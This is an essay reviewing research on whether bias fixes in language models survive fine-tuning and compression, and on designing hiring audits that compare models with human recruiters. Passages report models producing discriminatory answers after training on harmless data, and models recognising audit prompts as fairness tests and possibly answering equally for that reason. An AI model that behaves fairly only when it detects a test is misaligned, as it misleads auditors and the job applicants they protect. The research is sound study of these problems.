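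For two of the models, the team measured bias every 500 training steps, up to 5,500. Bias rose in both the debiased and ordinary copies, which the team took as a sign of relearning. All three sets of training data had between 1.6 and 2.5 masculine words for every feminine one. The labels could also teach bias. A label stating that "A woman is walking" follows from "A nurse is walking" teaches the model that nurses are women, even though neither sentence is objectionable. An employer's records could do the same by pairing unobjectionable résumés with prejudiced decisions.

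The rising curves probably exaggerate how much bias the models relearned. At the first step, the classifier can't yet tell a surgeon from a nurse, so it has little opportunity to treat men and women differently. Some of the gap would appear simply because it was learning the task. Comparing the debiased and ordinary models at the same step is more informative, and the debiased models were often no better, even early on. But the team had first measured the debiasing on a different kind of test, so it may never have worked on these tasks. The share of the debiasing that survived fine-tuning therefore can't be calculated from these results.

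In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) examined how much the starting model affects bias after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they debiased the model at various strengths, added random noise to it, or replaced it with a version that had no pre-training.

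Debiasing the starting model did little to change the gender gaps in recognising occupations. At every strength of debiasing, the model was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". The pattern of gaps across 28 occupations was also nearly the same without pre-training, with a correlation of 0.93. The share of women among an occupation's biographies predicted its gap far better than the starting model's bias did.

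Balancing the fine-tuning data barely helped either. When the team equalized the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the gaps in the pre-trained model hardly changed. In the toxicity task, the pre-trained model remained biased against certain groups even after the team removed every comment that mentioned them. It classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Only a model with no pre-training lost the bias. A company that carefully cleans its own data may therefore still get a biased model, because the bias can come from pre-training.

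The three studies conflict less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues used six datasets and claimed only that the effect of debiasing partly survived fine-tuning. Kaneko and colleagues misreported that study as using two datasets about gender and finding that fine-tuning did not affect debiased models. Steed and colleagues thought their own results tended to support Jin and colleagues' claim, since both studies suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite some of a model's earlier biases.

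The kind of fix also differed. In the hate speech experiments, the model learned not to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of hatred, and was then trained on a similar task where that lesson still applied. The other two teams mostly altered general associations between words, then trained the model for a task that the fix had not addressed. If this explains the different results, a fix made on hiring decisions should survive further training for hiring better than a fix to a model's general stereotypes. But all of these models are far smaller than the ones employers use now, and none of the studies tested interview decisions.

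### When acceptable training spreads to people

Relearning and overwriting both concern a bias the model once had. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) showed that fine-tuning on data that contain nothing objectionable can also make a model give discriminatory answers.

They used a language model to write 1,000 questions and answers in which choosing by sex is normal, such as selecting animals for breeding. They fine-tuned four small open models from Alibaba and Meta on these examples, then asked each model 1,000 questions about the equal treatment of men and women, including at work. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how unacceptable it was, and they counted the answers that scored 70 or more. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same models on examples about sharing research data and computer code.

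| Model | Unacceptable answers before fine-tuning | After training on animals | After training on data sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 34.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 29.2% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 43.6% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% | 51.1% | 3.4% |

The last column helps to rule out overwriting, in which fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless. Earlier researchers found that such fine-tuning made models more willing to answer harmful requests. If overwriting were the main cause here, training on data sharing should have done similar damage, but the answers about men and women changed very little.

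A company could easily miss the problem. Filtering the training data would not help, because each example is acceptable. On three broad safety tests, the models trained on animals gave unacceptable answers at most 3.3% of the time, about the same as before that training.

Bakman and colleagues think the cause lies in how the model represents questions. "Which calves should the farm keep?" and "Which applicants should the firm keep?" have a similar structure, so their activations, the lists of numbers inside the model, are similar too. Take a single layer that multiplies an activation *h* by a table of weights *W*. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ*W*, the output becomes

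h(W + ΔW) = hW + hΔW

Because the change, *h*Δ*W*, depends on *h*, two questions with nearly the same *h* produce nearly the same change, even if only one of them resembles the training data. The change that leads the model to choose calves by sex also affects its answer about applicants.

The team tested this explanation in two ways. First, they added to the original models' activations the average shift that fine-tuning had caused on the training questions. This produced more unacceptable answers than a random shift of the same kind. Second, they altered the activations during fine-tuning so that the training questions looked less like the test questions. In most cases this substantially reduced unacceptable answers, while the models still learned most of what the examples taught. The equation is only a guide, because real models have many layers and are not linear, but the experiments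 support the idea that similarity between questions is part of the cause.

The remedies that worked best used examples from the affected area. Adding 25 acceptable answers about men and women to the 1,000 about animals was enough to prevent the problem. The team ran the same experiment on privacy, where a model trained on sharing research data might mishandle private data, and on physical safety, where a model trained on descriptions of dangerous acts might give dangerous advice. Preventing the problem took 50 extra examples for privacy. For physical safety, it took 10 with the Llama models and 50 with the Qwen models.

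Putting good examples in the prompt also nearly eliminated the problem in all three areas, except in Llama-3-8B's answers about gender. General safety examples were much less effective. They did not reliably help with privacy, even when they outnumbered the original training examples four to one, and they modestly improved the Qwen models' answers about gender. An instruction to distinguish carefully between contexts lowered the rate of unacceptable answers about privacy by up to 6 points, but sometimes raised it in the other two areas.

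Someone has to know which area is at risk before they can write examples for it. A farm supplier has no obvious reason to test its livestock model for bias against job applicants, unless its personnel department later uses it.

The experiment shows that this kind of spread is possible, but not how common it is. The team built the test questions to resemble the training questions. Rewording them reduced the problem considerably in the Qwen models and less consistently in the Llama models, but neither returned to normal. The figures are shares of answers that another model judged unacceptable, not callback gaps, so an employer can't use a rise from 3% to 51% to work out how many more men than women the model would invite to an interview.

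One of the team's experiments came closer to hiring and used ordinary training data. In Dolly, a popular public dataset, they found 391 questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. After training on these, the models were more likely to give unacceptable answers to questions such as which applicants to avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee, where the options included older, disabled and immigrant applicants. Training on 391 random examples from the same dataset had a smaller effect. But asking a model to reject someone for belonging to a group is very different from giving it a pair of résumés.

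### Reapplying a fix and training more carefully

A developer could reapply a bias fix after fine-tuning, in case fine-tuning damaged it. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes BiasUnlearn, a fix that takes little computation to reapply. It trains a model to assign lower probability to stereotyped sentences and higher probability to their opposites, while keeping its other predictions close to the original. If the opposites start to become more probable than the stereotyped sentences, the method swaps the two sets to prevent the bias from reversing. The training produces a small set of extra weights, which developers can add to a model without retraining the rest.

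The team trained these extra weights on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B that had only been pre-trained, then added them to the versions that their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They tested the models on StereoSet, a benchmark that measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50% as the ideal. The transferred weights lowered the instruction-following Mistral model's score from 65.2% to 53.6% and the Llama model's from 66.0% to 50.8%, closing 76% and 95% of the gap to the ideal. The models' performance on other tasks fell only a little.

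Liu and colleagues conclude that bias becomes fixed in pre-training and that models fine-tuned from an unbiased one will be essentially unbiased too, but their experiment doesn't show this because they added the fix after the instruction training. To test the claim, they would have to debias the base model first and then fine-tune it. Bakman and colleagues' results are also evidence against the claim, since models that had given almost no unacceptable answers about gender gave many after fine-tuning on animals.

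The experiment supports a sensible routine in which a developer trains the fix once and supplies it to customers to add after their own fine-tuning. The fix may work less well on a model that a customer has changed heavily. It also depends on customers adding it, a problem that also followed the repair of the hospital algorithm.

Another option is to change the fine-tuning itself. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error, which gives it little reason to improve on rare cases. Suppose 900 sentences have an error of 1 each and 100 have an error of 3, for an average of 1.2. Lowering the error on the large group by 0.2 improves the average by 0.18. Lowering the error on the small group by a full point improves it by only 0.1, so training tends to neglect that group. A method called distributionally robust optimisation minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

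minimise over all models: the largest of the groups' average errors

*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) adapted this idea to social bias. Its method, RobustDebias, sorts sentences into groups automatically, gives extra weight to kinds of bias that are rare in the data, and focuses on the sentences with the largest errors in each group. The researchers tested it on BERT and three similar models, using three sets of template sentences about people's gender, race, religion and other traits. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models preferred the stereotyped sentence in StereoSet 59% to 70% of the time, compared with 52% to 56% with RobustDebias.

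The improvement was consistent across all twelve combinations of model and data. However, the researchers tested each model after fine-tuning it only once per method, so the figures don't show whether another round of ordinary training would undo the benefit. The sentences were also much more explicitly about social groups than a typical company's data. Because RobustDebias works during fine-tuning, customers would have to use it every time they fine-tuned a model.

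Both methods aim for a balanced preference between sentences, but that balance, like a callback gap of zero, can hide opposite effects that cancel out. Neither study tested hiring decisions. Activation editing would need similar tests after fine-tuning, which could move the directions that the edit relies on.

### Compression after the fix

Companies also change a model's weights to run it more cheaply. Quantization, the most common way to compress a model, stores each weight less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16, so many slightly different weights are stored as the same value.

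Compression could in principle erase a fix. Suppose debiasing moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. If the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.5, and the change to that weight is lost. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that compression can undo unlearning, the family of methods that includes BiasUnlearn.

The largest study of compression and bias is *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026). It compared ten models with 50 compressed versions on 13 tests of bias. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 11.4% of the changes in overall scores were statistically significant. Among those, bias increased about as often as it decreased.

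Individual answers changed much more than overall scores. In one test based on long conversations, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score did not change significantly. In two multiple-choice tests, 13% to 14% of answers changed. The answers most likely to change were those on which the model had been uncertain. In hiring, these would presumably be decisions about candidates near the cut-off, so compression might change who gets an interview without changing the callback gap. A matched-pair audit could detect some of these changes by counting the pairs in which only one candidate gets a callback, as well as measuring the gap.

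Averages also hid differences between groups. Across the compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people became 10.3% less common, while those about men became 7% more common. Precision mattered more than model size. Compressing to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall measures, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods, whereas larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

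Hua and colleagues included two tests that resemble an audit. Models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year in one and whether a borrower will default in the other, while the researchers varied traits such as gender. Compression had a negligible effect on the overall scores in both. That is mildly reassuring for employers who use compressed models, but the study did not compare debiased models with never-debiased ones, so it can't show whether a particular fix survived compression. Federico Marcuzzi and colleagues, who tested seven forms of compression in 2026, found that the effects differed from model to model.

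### The missing hiring audit

No one seems to have published a matched-pair hiring audit of the same debiased model before and after fine-tuning. Such an audit would be the most useful test for comparing models with people, because recruiters also keep learning after a course on bias. Existing studies measure classifier errors, preferences between sentences, or answers that another model judged unacceptable, and none of these measures can be converted into a callback gap.

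Researchers could run this audit fairly easily. They could take an open model with a known gap, debias one of two copies, and audit both before and after fine-tuning them on the same data. With the 24,024 matched pairs that Gao and colleagues used for race, the four audits would require about 192,000 yes-or-no answers. If names changed the answer in 6% of pairs, the standard error would be about 0.16 percentage points for each gap and roughly 0.3 for the estimate of how much the fix had weakened, so researchers could distinguish a loss of 1 point from chance.

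The choice of training data would matter as much as the size of the audit. Fine-tuning on a company's past hiring decisions would test whether the model relearns bias, and fine-tuning on text with no information about race or gender would test whether further training overwrites the debiasing. Fine-tuning on examples of harmless selection, such as choosing suppliers or livestock, would show whether the spread that Bakman and colleagues found in written answers also affects who gets an interview. An employer can already run part of this test by auditing its own model before and after fine-tuning to see whether the gap has grown, but it would need a copy that was never debiased to find out why.

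## Whether the same audit means the same thing for a person and a model

Even if researchers ran the missing hiring audit on a debiased model, they might not be able to tell whether its fix had lasted better than a recruiter's training, because the two audits measure different things. A 2-point callback gap among employers comes from many managers filling real jobs, while the same gap in a model comes from one program whose answers nobody will act on.

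### What changes when a model takes the employer's place

An employer who calls an applicant back gives up time for an interview and may end up paying that person's wages. A model's callback decision usually costs no money and takes no interview slot. This is probably one reason why 11 of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues audited had callback rates above 40%, while large American employers contacted about a quarter of applicants.

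Audits of employers also average over many decision makers. In *Audits as Evidence* (2019), Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters estimated how much callback rates vary from job to job. In one set of results, employers called back 17.7% of White applicants and 15.3% of Black applicants, a gap of 2.4 points. The variance of the gap across jobs follows from their other estimates:

variance of gap = 0.095 + 0.084 − 2 × 0.084 = 0.011

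The first two numbers are the variances of the White and Black callback rates, and the third is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The gap's variance is 0.011, so its standard deviation is roughly 10 percentage points, about four times the average gap of 2.4 points. Some jobs must have had far larger gaps than the average, and others much smaller ones or gaps in favour of Black applicants. A model's gap comes from a single decision maker. An applicant can avoid a prejudiced manager by applying elsewhere, but will meet the same model at every firm that uses it.

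Names cause another problem because, as Keita and colleagues point out, they convey education, income and citizenship as well as race. If employers avoid a name because they associate it with poverty, that appears in the audit as racial bias. A model may have learned different associations with the same name, in which case an audit of employers and an audit of the model test different things even if they use identical names.

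Keita and colleagues also asked four models to identify each profile's group from the name and a line about the applicant's affiliations. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. The study therefore compared applicants with a recognisable background to applicants without one.

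With a model, researchers can state an applicant's race outright instead of implying it with a name. Wang and colleagues did this with 29 models and compared the results with past correspondence audits. Employers had given Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than White applicants, while post-trained models selected Black applicants 9% more often. Disabled applicants got 41% fewer positive responses from employers and 6% fewer from models. Some of the difference between employers and models may come from how race was signalled, since employers had to guess it from a name.

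### Heckman's criticism and Neumark's reply

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that an audit can find discrimination where there is none, or miss it where it exists, even if the applications match perfectly. A résumé leaves out a lot, and employers have to guess at the rest. Suppose they believe that two groups are equally good on average, but that hidden qualities vary more in one group than in the other. Let *x* be the quality shown on the résumé, *c* the employer's bar, and σ the spread of hidden qualities that the employer expects. If those qualities follow a bell curve,

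chance of a callback = Φ((x − c) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

If a résumé falls one unit short of the bar, and hidden qualities have a spread of 1 among White applicants and 0.8 among Black applicants, the callback rates are 15.9% and 10.6%. That gap of 5.3 points favours White applicants, although the employer thinks no better of them on average. If the same résumé were one unit above the bar, the rates would be 84.1% and 89.4%, and the gap would favour Black applicants by the same amount. A wider spread helps applicants who fall short, because a hidden strength is more likely to lift them over the bar, but hurts those already above it, because a hidden weakness is more likely to drop them below.

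Someone turned down because the employer judged them by their group might still call it discrimination. But the size and even the direction of the gap an audit measures depend on the quality of the résumés the researchers happened to send.

In 2012, the economist David Neumark published a solution for audits that include both stronger and weaker résumés. If employers value qualifications equally in both groups, but better qualifications raise callbacks more for one group, the formula implies that employers expect a smaller spread in that group. Researchers can then estimate the difference in spread and remove its effect. In the 2004 résumé experiment, better résumés helped applicants with White-sounding names more. In such a selective market, the smaller spread would have lowered these applicants' callbacks, so correcting for it strengthened the evidence of discrimination against Black applicants.

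In 2019, Neumark and Judith Rich applied the correction to other, earlier field experiments. Just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to near zero, changed direction or lost statistical significance, but the housing estimates were robust.

Heckman's criticism is especially awkward for comparisons between people and models, because a typical applicant can fall short of an employer's standard but exceed a model's. The employers in the 2004 experiment rejected more than 90% of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%. Even if the employers and the model had made the same assumptions about each group, they could have shown opposite gaps.

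The quality of the applications does affect the gaps audits find in models. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash give a score out of 10 to 172,800 combinations of freelancers and projects. On average, men with Arabic-sounding names scored almost the same as men with European names. But among freelancers who matched the project perfectly, men with Arabic-sounding names scored 0.026 points lower, while their penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller. An audit of only perfect matches would therefore have found a slight bias against them, and an audit of inexperienced but otherwise ideal freelancers would have found a slight bias in their favour. These effects are tiny compared with the 2.25-point penalty for inexperience.

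With a model, researchers can measure the gap between groups at every level of applicant quality, and they don't need Neumark's assumption that the decision maker values qualifications equally in both groups. Measuring the gap this way with employers would take several audits.

### An audit of five models that found no reliable gap

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the format of the question changes an audit's result. They used twelve applications each for jobs, loans and emergency medical care, and tried 40 different names on every application. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, scored each application from 1 to 5, gave it a yes or no, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed. Including some extra checks, this took 40,726 requests.

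The researchers planned 36 comparisons. For each of the three fields, in each of the three formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap was 0.2 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names, which could easily be chance. On the five-point scale in hiring, Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher, which was also not significant after the correction.

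A study can also find no disparity because it is too weak to detect one. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the medical rankings and ran their usual analysis on the altered data.

| Planted disparity | Disparity the analysis found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |

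The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero, so the study could have missed a small bias in the medical rankings. In hiring, the researchers added 600 more groups of four and used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. They could rule out a racial gap of 0.067 places, the size an earlier study had reported, in the hiring rankings but not in the loan or medical rankings.

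The small number of applications is a more serious limitation. If most of the twelve were far from the cut-off, the gap would be near zero even in a model that used race to decide close cases. An audit by Gao and colleagues, which used about 6,000 job postings, had found that one of the five models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, favoured Black-sounding names by 1.04 points.

### Recognising the test

Some of the groups of four contained the same application under four names, and others contained applications of different quality. Vohra and Ravikiran also made control groups in which race did not vary. In a separate session, they showed the models their own earlier requests and asked what each had been for.

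| Applications in the group | What else differed | Groups that the models ranked as tied | Requests that the models described, in their own words, as a fairness or bias test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Race, signalled by name | 100% | 89% |
| Identical | A hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality | Race, signalled by name | 0% | 2% |
| Different quality | Names from a single group | 0% | 5% |

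When the researchers gave the models a list of possible purposes instead, the models picked the fairness test for every group of identical applications. But they also picked it for 74% of the groups in the last row, which did not test for racial bias. Listing the answer evidently encouraged the models to choose it, so the descriptions they wrote themselves are the better guide.

An open audit of this kind is like asking a manager directly about her bias, whereas employers in a correspondence audit aren't told they are being tested. The nearest equivalent of a correspondence audit for a model is a set of applications of varying quality, with the names rotated so that each race appears equally often on strong and weak applications.

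### Being listed first or last

In those mixed groups, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. List order therefore mattered about as much as the applicant's race or gender.

The direction of the order effect varies between models. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four other models a stronger and a weaker résumé, and all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. When it came first, two of the models chose it less than half the time. As in the other audit, names had no significant overall effect.

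In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on AI assessment in recruitment, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) report that human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not. Order effects suggest that models have irregularities of their own, though an employer can easily correct this one by running each list in several orders and averaging the results.

### The dispute over charitable aid

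Vohra and Ravikiran were responding to *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which had 14 models judge appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models scored appeals one at a time on a five-point scale, appeals with Asian names scored 0.05 points higher than those with White names, and appeals with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names. When the models ranked appeals side by side, those with Asian names placed 0.067 ranks lower than those with White names, and those with Black names placed about the same as those with White names. Lukk concluded that the format of an audit can reverse the direction of bias.

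Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, lending or medicine. When they reran Lukk's appeals on their own five models, the effects were in the same direction as his, but the margins of error were too wide for the result to count as a replication. They suggest that the reversal may depend on something in the aid appeals, or on forcing models to rank identical candidates, which their own audit did not do. Both of Lukk's effects were small, so the disputed differences would rarely decide who gets a job.

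The two studies also differ on what equal treatment in an open audit means. Lukk had the models divide $10,000 among several appeals. When the appeals differed only in names that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the stories differed too, it split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. He suggests that in the first case the models may have recognised a bias test and given the desirable answer. As evidence, he notes that they seldom split the money equally when the appeals differed only in the cause of hardship, such as a layoff or a drinking problem.

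But many people would consider the cause of hardship, unlike a name, a reason to give one person more than another. A hobby is a better control, and Vohra and Ravikiran's models also tied the applications that differed by hobby. The models may simply have been giving equal answers to equal applications. However, they also described the hobby comparisons as fairness tests and may have tied the applications for that reason, so the experiment can't settle which explanation is right.

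The rise to $121 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction, so chance gaps raise the average instead of cancelling out. Such gaps can easily arise when the stories differ, but not when the splits are equal.

### Why recent audits disagree

Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no bias, Gao and colleagues found mostly small gaps in favour of Black-sounding names, and Karvonen and Marks found large ones. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the audits tested different things. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts with no limit on how many applicants could pass, while Karvonen and Marks found their largest gaps when the prompt included a real company's details. Results also depend on the outcome measured. Gerszberg and colleagues found that some models favour women in hiring but men in pay.

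Design mistakes can also create a gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points. But their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications in that part of the study. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

A model can look fair because it can't tell good candidates from bad ones. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased also failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A yes-or-no format can make a more capable model look fair too. In Roy and colleagues' study, the model MiniMax-M3 lowered a software engineer's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, but it still shortlisted that résumé every time. Changing the name is unlikely to affect a decision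 that stayed the same after such a large change in qualifications. An audit should therefore include some candidates with unequal qualifications to test whether the model responds to merit.

### When many employers use similar models

A small gap in one model may do more harm than the same average gap among employers if other models reject the same people. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested this with ten open models from different developers, each before and after post-training. The models chose between two candidates for a vacancy, and the researchers varied one candidate's race, gender and age. They repeated each choice 20 times, putting that candidate first in half the runs.

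Post-training made the models better at choosing candidates whose skills and experience fitted the job, and it made them agree with each other more. A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival in more than half of the runs. The share of candidates excluded in this way rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. If each model had favoured one of the two candidates at random, the share would have been about 1%.

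Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But bias also affected who was shut out. After post-training, the models shut out 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, and the rate for combinations of race, gender and age ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training. Shifts by race and gender were less consistent, and much of the change came from a few unusual models.

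These figures probably overstate how often a real applicant would be rejected everywhere, because each candidate faced the same rival in all ten models, whereas real applicants compete with different people for each job. The models were also small enough to run on one chip, and the profiles were simpler than real résumés.

Even so, the study shows why an audit of one model is hard to compare with an audit of a labour market. A regulator can pursue the minority of employers that discriminate most, but Wang and colleagues found similar patterns of bias in models from every developer they tested, so applicants have fewer places to avoid that bias. However, if a few models make most of the decisions, fixing those models would help far more applicants than training one firm's recruiters.

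### A direct comparison

The closest thing to a direct test so far is a study from Ecuador, *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025). The researchers hired 277 freelance recruiters, supposedly to try out a recruitment platform. For each of ten vacancies, the recruiters chose between two similar applicants, one of whom the researchers had randomly presented as a woman, a Venezuelan migrant, or gay or lesbian. Software agents running on GPT-4o-mini chose from the same pairs. The agents' choices differed from the recruiters' even when the researchers gave each agent a particular recruiter's background. The spread of the recruiters' choices most closely resembled a mixture of 89% random choices and 11% machine-like decisions.

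To learn whether bias is easier to remove from models than from people, researchers would have to try to debias both groups and follow them afterward.

1. **Use the same applications.** Each recruiter and model gets batches of ten applications for a vacancy with two interview places. Every batch exists in two versions that differ only in the name on one application. A model judges both versions in separate requests, and different recruiters judge one version each. The limit of two interviews gives people and models the same overall callback rate.
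2. **Give the recruiters a reason to care.** Hoffmann and colleagues suggest telling recruiters that the profiles are artificial but that their answers will determine which real candidates the platform recommends to them. Some applications should clearly lack a requirement, to check that both recruiters and models notice.
3. **Match the interventions.** In one arm, recruiters read a short reminder about bias before every batch, and the model gets the same text in every prompt. In another, recruiters take a course and the researchers fine-tune a copy of the model to reduce its bias. The comparison groups get a course or fine-tuning of the same length on an unrelated subject.
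4. **Measure four times.** The first measurement comes straight after the intervention and the second six weeks later. The third uses a different occupation and a different employer's instructions. Before the fourth, recruiters study a file of past hiring decisions that favoured one group, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the same file.
5. **Ask what the study was about.** Recruiters and models answer in their own words at the end, so that the researchers can see who recognised the test.

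Each group's result would be the share retained at each later measurement. The second measurement mainly tests the recruiters, because the model's weights stay frozen, while the third and fourth test both. After the fourth, the recruiters might take the bias in the file back to their jobs, so the researchers would have to explain the exercise to them and could test whether the explanation worked.

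### How many decisions it would take

The number of matched pairs needed to detect a gap depends on how large the gap is and how often the pairs split. With *s* for the share of pairs that split and *g* for the gap, both written as fractions,

pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × s / g²

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the two names in a pair got different outcomes in 5.8% of pairs, and the gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 1,000 pairs (7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0212²), where 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. If the same share of pairs got different outcomes, detecting a gap of 0.5 points would take about 18,000 pairs, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

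Testing an intervention takes more pairs than detecting a gap, because comparing a treated group's gap with an untreated group's doubles the variance. If the intervention halves a 2.12-point gap, the study needs about 8,100 pairs in each group.

People would probably split more pairs than models do, because two recruiters often disagree about the same application. If two recruiters each called back a random quarter of applicants, they would disagree about 37.5% of them. The last column of the table assumes that 30% of pairs split.

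| What the study should detect | Pairs needed if 5.8% split | Pairs needed if 30% split |
|---|---|---|
| A gap of 2.12 points | 1,000 | 5,200 |
| A gap of 0.5 points | 18,200 | 94,200 |
| The halving of a 2.12-point gap, for each of two groups | 8,100 | 41,900 |

All of these numbers are manageable for a model. Bone and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million answers in about 24 hours on a single chip. For people, 41,900 pairs in each of two groups would mean about 168,000 decisions. At two minutes each, one measurement would take recruiters around 5,600 hours, and all four would take more than 22,000. Judging whole batches would add reading time, since only one application in each batch carries the changed name.

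Researchers could reduce the cost by having the same recruiter judge both versions of a batch several weeks apart, which would remove some of the disagreement between recruiters. They could also try many fixes on models first, where failed tests are inexpensive, and then test only the most promising reminder or course on recruiters.

More decisions can't make up for too few decision makers. A study with 20 recruiters would mostly measure the habits of those 20, however many applications they read. The same is true of a study with one model, and adding nine similar models would help less than it seems, because their decisions are correlated.
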